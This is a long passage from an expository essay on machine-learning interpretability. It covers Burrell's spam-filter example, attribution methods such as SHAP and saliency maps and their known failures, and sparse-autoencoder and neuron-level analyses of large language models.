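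The word "please" is at best weak evidence of spam, not a reason of that sort. Spam in the training set presumably contained it more often than legitimate email did. It contributed to the filter's decision in the same way that three years at an address contributed to the lender's.

However, Burrell's deletion test shows less than it may seem to. An email that scores just above 0 will fall below it when someone deletes a few words with positive weights, even if all the weights are sensible. A person could also change their mind about an email if someone removed every reference to money. The word "Nigeria" is better evidence, because it would be a useful clue for a human reader but made almost no difference to the filter's score.

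Training sets all the weights together, so a word's weight depends on what the other words already contribute. If the filter could identify the Nigerian scams in its training set from other words, giving "Nigeria" more weight would have reduced the error very little. The word may have been common in scams and still have ended up with a weight near zero, so its weight doesn't measure how suspicious it is.

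### Why a short list of words can mislead

Burrell warns that explaining the filter's decisions with a one-sentence description, or with a list of the ten spammiest words in an email, would give an understanding that is "at best incomplete and at worst false reassurance".

A numerical example shows this incompleteness. The handout's sample email contains 45 of the filter's words. Suppose the ten spammiest words in an email like this together raise its score by 2.0, and the other 35 each lower it by 0.06. Those 35 words lower the score by 2.1 in total, so, ignoring the constant, the email scores −0.1 and reaches the inbox. Yet the list of ten words would strongly suggest that the filter had marked it as spam.

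False reassurance can happen even when the list is accurate. If the filter's owner learns that "money" and "please" made the difference in the scam email, she will probably think the filter detected somebody begging for money, which is a sensible reason to be suspicious. But the filter has nothing that corresponds to begging, and it would have added the same two weights if the words had been in unrelated paragraphs. The owner has supplied the connection between them, and she may now trust the filter with emails where that connection matters.

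*Programming Exercise 6* contains a small example of this. It prints the 15 words with the largest weights, which include "our", "will", "most", "nbsp", "lo" and "ga". It then explains that an email is likely to count as spam if it contains words such as "guarantee", "remove", "dollar" and "price". All four are on the list, and they are the ones a person would expect to find there. The explanation does not mention "our", which has the largest weight.

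Some of the stranger entries can be explained. "Nbsp" is a code for a space in web formatting. The handout shows the program converting "EC2", the name of an Amazon service, into "ecnumb", so "basenumb", another word on the list, is probably what remains of "base64", a method of encoding email content. The program also shortens "this" to "thi", and "ga" may be "gas" shortened the same way. Working this out requires knowing how people format email and how the program alters words, which the weights alone don't show.

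### Two problems under one name

Burrell presents the filter as an example of the mismatch. Neither lack of access nor network depth explains the mismatch here, because nobody was hiding anything and the filter has no hidden layer, so each word's contribution to the score is its weight. The filter also lacks the digit network's instability. When gtraskas (2018), in *Spam Classification*, trained a filter on the course's data, "our" had a weight of 0.500614 and "click" had a weight of 0.465916, which agrees closely with Burrell's figures.

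Burrell's description of the mismatch includes both remaining candidates. "Human-scale reasoning" concerns how many things a person can keep track of, and "semantic interpretation" concerns whether those things mean anything to the person.

Scale doesn't explain very well why the filter is hard to understand. Nobody can hold 1,899 weights in mind, but a typical email uses only a few dozen of them, so a patient person with a spreadsheet could check the whole calculation for one email in a few minutes. They would then know precisely how the filter reached its decision, but still not understand why the word "our" should make an email suspicious.

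The two problems can also occur separately. If someone reduced the filter to "our", "click" and "please", it would be small enough to memorise, but the question about "our" would remain. MYCIN had the reverse problem, since physicians could understand each rule but had no overview of them all.

Spammers have long exploited the gap in meaning. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) explains that statistical filters work in a "token world", which may not match what a human reader takes from a message. A person sees at once that "viagra", "vi@gra" and "v1agra" are the same word, but a filter treats them as unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the others. This would happen even if the filter's vocabulary contained only three words.

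In Burrell's defence, the problems make each other worse. "Nigeria" is hard to interpret partly because its weight depends on 1,898 other words. If the filter used only three words, a programmer could remove them one at a time, retrain the filter, and see how the remaining weights change. With 1,899 words this becomes impractical, because there are about 1.8 million pairs alone.

But the distinction still matters for the remedies, which were the point of her classification. Reducing the number of features helps with scale, but it would probably leave "our" at the top of the list. To deal with meaning, a designer would have to use features that people treat as reasons, such as whether the sender asks for money in advance. A person or another program would then have to decide which emails have that feature. If a program does it, the same questions arise about that program.

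### What small models and old email can show

Burrell's larger claim is about systems of the size that companies use, which are much larger than her two programs. She argues that a model simple enough to understand almost completely is unlikely to be very useful, because accuracy requires complexity. Her audit illustrates this claim but doesn't test it, because she didn't compare her simple spam filter with a complicated one. The simple filter also classified most emails correctly. Rudin's rule list, which roughly matched a proprietary risk score, is a counterexample for at least one kind of data.

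Larger systems are likely to be harder to follow. *Programming Exercise 6* mentions that practical filters often use 10,000 to 50,000 words, and the exercise leaves out the email headers, which contain the sender's address and other useful information.

The same expectation is less secure for meaning. Burrell's filter could not have recognised the scam's genre whatever its weights, because the program discarded word order before the filter received the words. "You owe me money" and "me owe you money" gave it the same input. This limitation comes from one way of representing text, and many later systems don't have it. A network that processes whole sentences might represent something much closer to "a stranger wants help moving a fortune", but researchers have to look inside the network to find out. The contrast between adding up words and reading by genre therefore can't be generalised to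 all machine learning.

The emails are also old. The handout takes them from the SpamAssassin Public Corpus, collected in the early 2000s, so the weights reflect the email of that time and of the people who contributed it. In an even older collection, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs that an email is legitimate because, according to the accompanying notes, the legitimate messages came from the contributors' own work and personal email.

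A sentence in the notes about where the data came from fully explains why the word "George" counts in an email's favour. It also shows that the word shouldn't count for a recipient who knows nobody called George. Readers couldn't have learned this by studying the weight itself, so publishing or simplifying the model wouldn't have helped.

### How a recent paper uses the typology

Wood and Rebera (2026) apply Burrell's categories to military systems in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They consider her insight that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system underappreciated, but they think "illiteracy" is too narrow a term for human limits. An expert may be able to understand each part of a model but not the whole, because it has too many connections or because developers replace it every few months, before anyone has finished reviewing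 it.

Wood and Rebera also separate what Burrell had treated together. They count the number of connections as opacity in practice. Under opacity in principle, they include layers whose meaning or connection to the task people cannot fully identify, along with some other causes, such as programs that rewrite themselves while running. Their division is close to the distinction between scale and meaning.

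Their paper sets aside certain small models because their limited size and complexity may make them transparent. Burrell's spam filter seems to be such a model. Its user can inspect every weight and repeat every sum, but still can't give a good reason why the word "our" should count against an email.

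## What can be proved about weights and attribution scores

Burrell saw no meaningful patterns in the weights of her digit-recognition network, but someone who studied them longer might have found some. We can resolve part of this uncertainty mathematically. Two networks can reach identical answers by different steps, and some changes to a network's weights don't affect anything it computes. A network with two hidden units is enough to prove both points.

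### Two procedures for one set of answers

Suppose a bank wants to flag joint loan applications that only one of the two applicants has signed. Let x₁ be 1 if the first applicant has signed and 0 if not, and let x₂ record the other signature in the same way. The bank needs a network whose output y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Programmers call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Here are two networks that compute it, where max(0, z) means z itself, or zero if z is negative:

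Counting network: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Comparing network: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| Signatures (x₁, x₂) | Counting: h₁, h₂ | Counting: y | Comparing: h₁, h₂ | Comparing: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone who read the weights would describe two different procedures. The counting network adds up the signatures and subtracts 2 if there is a second one. The comparing network measures how much the two inputs differ. Suppose an applicant asks why the bank didn't flag her fully signed form. The answer is that the form has two signatures if the bank used the counting network, and that the two boxes match if it used the comparing network. The boxes also match on a blank form, and the comparing network's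 hidden layer has the same values for a blank form as for a fully signed one.

Testing any number of ordinary forms would not reveal which network the bank is using, because the two networks can differ only on inputs other than 0 and 1. Suppose a scanner records a smudged signature as 0.5. If both signatures are smudged, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0.

The bank could at least look at the weights to see which formula it has, but with a slightly larger network, even that may not be enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same function, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections, and found 85 that still gave the right answers when everything else was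 deleted. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for units that behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps. To test a match, they altered the units' values and checked that the output changed as it should under that procedure. Both procedures passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. Davidson relied on causation to decide which of a person's plausible reasons was the one they acted on, but in this network a causal test could not decide between two incompatible procedures.

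The result may partly reflect the simplicity of the task. Apart from added noise, the network had only four different inputs, so there were few chances to rule out a wrong reading. The number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four functions at once. But it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two units per layer to about 910,000 with five. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody can search a large network exhaustively, so it is unclear how far the problem extends. It may not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict or adjust the output, since any explanation that works will do, but it matters more to someone who wants to know which consideration, if any, the network acted on.

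### Changes to weights that change nothing

Many sets of weights describe the counting network equally well. A programmer can swap two hidden units along with their connections, which only changes which of them has the label h₁. She can also rescale a unit, by multiplying the weights that enter it by a positive number and dividing the weights that leave it by the same number. If she rescales h₁ by 10 and leaves h₂ alone, the network becomes

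h₁ = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = 0.1h₁ − 2h₂

and every output stays the same, for smudged signatures as well as clear ones.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts these freedoms. A layer of *d* units has *d*! possible orderings, so Burrell's 25 hidden units have about 1.6 × 10²⁵. In ReLU networks, rescaling adds one free choice of scale per unit, because max(0, 10z) is 10 times max(0, z). Burrell's units always produce values between 0 and 1, so they can't be rescaled this way.

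So nobody can judge an input's importance from the size of one hidden weight. The 10s in the rescaled network are no more important than the 1s they replaced. Even in the lender's formula, the weight for income depends on the unit. It is 0.05 because the lender counts income in thousands, and would be 0.00005 if the lender counted single units of currency. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that the weights of such formulas may not reliably indicate importance when the features have different scales.

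The weights can still be informative when taken together. A rescaled network performs the same steps in different units of measurement, like a recipe in ounces instead of grams. Rescaling preserves the sign of every weight and the ratios between weights that enter the same unit, so a reader can still see that the counting network adds its inputs and the comparing network subtracts one from the other.

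According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), Rolnick and Kording proved that under certain conditions a researcher can work out all of a network's weights from its function, apart from their order and scale. This requires the function's values for inputs of every size, but the bank's ordinary forms supply only four. The conditions also don't always hold. Some networks have additional redundancies, and the paper's results suggest that deeper networks are more likely to have them.

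When Burrell retrained her network, she got different boxes. Reordering can't explain this, because it would have given her the same 25 boxes in new positions.

### Scores for inputs

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for one particular output, without examining the hidden units. In gradient saliency, one of the simplest methods, a feature's score is the rate at which the output would change if that feature alone changed slightly. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the scores as a second image, called a saliency map.

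LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original, and uses the weights of that sum as scores. If the model is already a weighted sum, like the lender's formula, both methods essentially return its weights, so the refused applicant would get the same scores as everyone else.

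Shapley values depend on the applicant. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method starts from a baseline, which may be one comparison case or the average over a group. It switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Since the changes may depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For a model with *p* features, the score of feature *j* is

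φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes *j*. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *j*.

In the signed-form example, the baseline is a blank form and the case to explain is a fully signed one. Adding the first signature raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second lowers it back to 0. Each signature therefore contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0, even though erasing either signature would make the bank flag the form.

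The lender's formula is easier because its features don't interact, so the order makes no difference. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. The refused applicant has an income of 40 thousand, two missed payments and three years at her address, which gives her a score of −1.3. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, 0.5 missed payments and five years at their address, and the average approved applicant is the same except for an income of 70 thousand.

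| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Average approved applicant | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −2.9 |

Both rows correctly account for the −1.3. But the main reason for the refusal is her missed payments in one row and her income in the other, although the model and applicant are the same. A baseline of zero for every feature would give income a positive score of 2.0.

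For these figures, the method treats the features as independent, so it fills in the average number of missed payments whatever the applicant's income. Another version of SHAP fills in values typical of people with her income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give a large score to a feature the model does not use.

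### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a misleading score, like the zeros for the two signatures, can occur in any reasonably flexible kind of model. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

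A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image and adds up each pixel's effects along the way. For the lender's formula, only the scores in the table satisfy both properties.

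The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes cases outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are.

Suppose the applicant has only the attribution scores to judge whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt her. Let *a* be her worst-case chance of being right across models in which more income helps, and *b* her worst-case chance across models in which it hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that *a* + *b* can't exceed 1, whatever rule she uses to turn the scores into an answer. Tossing a coin would also give her a sum of 1, with *a* and *b* both at 0.5.

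The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. Suppose the applicant earns 40 thousand, and a model that uses only income gives 0 at that income and 2 at 80 thousand. If the baseline is a person with 80 thousand, completeness requires a score of −2 for the applicant's income. In one version of the model, the output rises steadily between 40 and 80. In another, it drops to −0.25 at 45 before climbing to 2. The score is −2 in both versions, but an extra 5 thousand raises her output in the first and lowers it in the second. Someone could also give the score any value by changing the output at 80 without changing the model's behaviour around 40.

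The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores may still be informative about the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They moved individual features up and down by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

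The tests of direction are weaker evidence against attribution scores than they appear. They used only the sign and size of the score, following published applications that interpret scores this way. This rule would fail even on the lender's formula, where income gets a negative score for everyone who earns less than the baseline, though more income always helps. A user who knew the baseline could divide the score of −0.5 by the income difference of −10 thousand to recover the correct weight of 0.05 per thousand. This objection does not apply to the theorem, which covers any rule for interpreting the scores.

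The theorem doesn't apply to linear models like the lender's. It does apply to questions about extremely small changes, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores still depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far away. The plain gradient answers those questions reliably, and the theorem doesn't cover it because its scores need not add up to the difference in output from a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a model is sensitive to a patch of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. But the lender could answer the refused applicant's simple question about income by entering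 a higher figure and reading the result.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the maps changed.

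"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a method's map of the important parts of a picture changes when the network's weights are randomised. For a picture of a junco, a small songbird, guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, produced much the same map even after the researchers had randomised every layer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of the picture using one of the network's later layers, passed the test because their maps changed considerably.

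In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird remained visible, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues point out that methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the shapes in the picture can dominate the map. Someone judging the map by eye would probably have missed the change in scores.

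"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes networks trained on images with shuffled labels. They memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still highlighted most of the digit. If the images had been medical scans and the shuffled labels diagnoses, a physician looking at such a map could have thought the network was using the right part of the scan.

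Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to several methods by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed. Later work has also made the test's results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to identify each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because it highlighted the object that mattered to the network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It plausibly failed earlier because almost any map will highlight the bird in a picture of a single bird.

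The result of a randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose similarity before and after randomisation was 0.963 out of 1 on one common measure. But only 10.9% of the highest-scoring tenth of the image was still in the top tenth afterwards, and chance would give 10%. Smooth maps without negative values can score highly on the first measure even when their peaks are in different places.

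If a map fails a well-designed version of the test, that is good evidence that it does not explain what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that it does, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to methods that look inside networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to their emotions because the analysis had not corrected for running many tests. The paper reports a similar result in which a simple classifier, trained on the internal values of a language network with random weights, predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The paper proposes running every analysis on a randomised network too, and counting only what the trained network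 adds.

### When the scores disagree

People who explain models often have several sets of scores to choose from. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

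Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a network trained on records of criminal defendants with seven features, including age and number of prior crimes. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-scoring words.

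On photographs, agreement between methods depended on which methods were compared and on the size of the features. LIME and an approximation of SHAP ranked image patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises without error, because the methods measure different things. For our refused applicant, the gradient gives missed payments the largest score, at −0.8 per payment, whereas her Shapley values put income first if the baseline is the average approved applicant. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values also depend on how far she is from that average. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression, which uses a formula like the lender's and converts the result into a probability.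 Model complexity therefore can't be the whole cause, although the neural networks they tested produced as much disagreement or more.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Data scientists would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The training also changes the model, so it can't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

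A different kind of disagreement arises when a lender retrains its model and uses the same attribution method both times. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, imagine a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which tend to vary together. Since each feature provides much of the same information, the model may rely more on income after one training run and more on the ratio after the next. The main reason for a refusal could then depend on the random numbers used in training. The paper reports this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

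Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs, and complete, meaning it orders every feature. If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, as models in a Rashomon set may, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The 68% figure calls for more caution than the proof because it depends on what counts as unstable. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both.

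One proposal is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. A lender could conclude from a tie that its data don't favour income over the debt ratio as a predictor. But an applicant's refusal came from one particular model, which may have relied heavily on her income, so the average would be a poor explanation of her refusal.

### Stating the baseline

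Defenders of attribution scores can accept most of these results and still argue that a score is meaningful once someone states what it is supposed to measure. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many known failures, including sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods, to users' unstated assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

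On this view, the lender's two explanations don't conflict. One explains why the applicant scored 1.9 below the average applicant, and the other why she scored 2.9 below the average approved applicant. People's explanations also depend on the comparison, as they did when she compared herself first with a neighbour and then with a colleague. The baseline serves the same purpose as the neighbour or colleague, so a lender that states its baseline makes clear which contrastive question it is answering.

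This reply works well for the lender's formula, where each contribution corresponds to a separate term. It works less well when features interact. Once the baseline is stated to be a blank form, the zeros for the two signatures are correct, but most people would want to know what happens if a signature is missing, not how to divide a total difference of zero between the two. Readers may also take a score as the answer to their own question, however it is labeled. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. Such scores can't generally support that inference.

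The reply also leaves open who should choose the baseline. A lender that doesn't want to tell people they earn too little could compare them with the average applicant instead of the average approved applicant. The explanation would then give our applicant's missed payments as the main reason, and every number in it would be correct.

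## Laboratory work inside large networks

Attribution scores are assigned to input features, so they don't show what happens between an applicant's details and the decision. In the lender's formula, that step is only addition. But a large network may compute something in between that corresponds to "bad risk", and a researcher who found it could perhaps explain a refusal in terms the applicant would recognise. Burrell looked for something like this in pictures of weights. Researchers now mostly study activations instead, which are the values that hidden units pass on for a given input. Unlike weights, activations vary with the input, so a researcher can compare the inputs that produce high and low values.

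### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a network's hidden units neurons, and say that a neuron fires when its activation is high. The simplest hope was that each neuron would fire for one recognisable thing. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats the original description, that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic.

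The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more internal features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose a network has only four neurons and uses a different pair for each of six concepts:

| Concept | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 3 and 4 |
| Loan | 1 and 3 |
| Rain | 2 and 4 |
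| Music | 1 and 4 |
| Bread | 2 and 3 |

Neuron 1 fires for cats, loans and music, so we can't interpret it alone. But a text about a cat and a loan produces the activations 2, 1, 1, 0, and no other mixture of the six concepts does. The scheme fails for a text about a cat and a car, which produces the same activations as one about a loan and rain (1, 1, 1, 1). A network can still work if such combinations are rare.

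A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the concepts. Researchers first record the activations of one layer while the original network processes a large amount of text. The autoencoder converts each list of activations, *x*, into a longer list of feature values *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them below zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each *d* is the pattern of neuron activity that belongs to one feature and *b* is a constant. Training looks for the patterns that minimise

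squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

while holding each pattern to a fixed length. As with the penalty on long rule lists, λ sets the price of complexity, so the autoencoder tries to account for each input with few features. Given 2, 1, 1, 0, a well-trained one would report a cat and a loan and leave the other four features near zero.

A researcher, or another language model, labels each of the autoencoder's features based on the texts on which it is most active. The label is a guess, which the researcher can test by changing the feature and watching the output. Lee (2024) describes a public example in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and added its pattern to the model's internal representation of every word. The chatbot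 then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever people asked. The feature was evidently related to the bridge, although it may also have represented other things.

### From Dallas to Austin

A single feature explains little about how a model reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how several features combined in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

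A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The researchers use a relative of the sparse autoencoder to build an approximate copy of the model, in which 30 million internal features replace the original neurons. They run the text through the copy and draw a graph of the active features and their effects on one another. They then remove the parts that contribute little, label the rest and group similar features by hand.

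In the graph for this sentence, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated other features that promoted naming a capital. These and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. When they ran the original sentence with these in place of the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

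Méloux and colleagues found that causal tests could not distinguish between two procedures in a very small network. The Dallas evidence is stronger because the language model could have produced any of thousands of words, and it produced the one that the labels predicted. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects. If the "Texas" features represented something else, "Sacramento" would be a remarkable coincidence. But the swap doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer went through Texas rather than the shortcut.

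This is much closer to a human reason than anything in the lender's formula. Someone defending the answer "Austin" would mention Texas, and a pattern representing Texas helped cause the model's answer. Davidson also required a favourable attitude, and another of the study's cases has something faintly like one. The model was completing a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had begun the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features affected the final word if done at that point, but not if done later. A word planned in advance is at least a little like a goal, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

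The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. A lender who relied on this method might have to tell many applicants that the method had found nothing, though loan decisions could be easier or harder to explain than the researchers' prompts. Even a successful graph shows only a small fraction of what the model does. Wherever the copy and the model disagree, the graph includes an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain why information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, because it takes as given the attention layers that move information from one word to another.

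### Whether neurons were readable all along

By 2025, many researchers had become disappointed with sparse autoencoders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different sets of features for the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

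One of those simpler methods is the linear probe. A researcher collects examples of the thing she wants to detect, averages the network's activations on them, and uses the result as a detector. A probe can find only what she already has examples of, whereas an autoencoder might find a concept nobody thought to look for. So although the comparison suggests that autoencoder features often fail to isolate the concept people care about, it doesn't prove that they are meaningless.

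*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible-looking features even from a network with random weights, so a readable list of labels is weak evidence by itself. This matters less for the Texas features, because their label predicted the effect of swapping them out.

Meaning may also not come in separate units. *The world inside neural networks*, from Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, describes research in which the days of the week lie on a loop in the space of activations and the years of history lie on a smooth curve. A feature labelled "Tuesday" would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

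In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons too early. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now maintains that researchers misread it and similar cases. When he looked again at the images that made the neuron fire, he saw that a cat's face and the front of a car share a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. The cat-and-car label gave no reason to expect a response to a pool table. Cat legs fit the V-shape label less obviously. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common element.

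Cammarata's general explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version.

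Cammarata's most quoted figure is for Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 his project at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model and used a different standard. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the new work a solid contribution and points out that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, have one main meaning.

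Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit as preliminary, and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as a single meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A judge could count these as three meanings or as one, the age of steam, depending on how strict they are.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests such descriptions more directly, though on another model from the same family. AI agents described what makes individual neurons fire. Using a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the alternative was random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. More impressively, text written using the descriptions could make neurons fire more strongly than anything in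 a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace how a model reaches its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of them represent something related to it.

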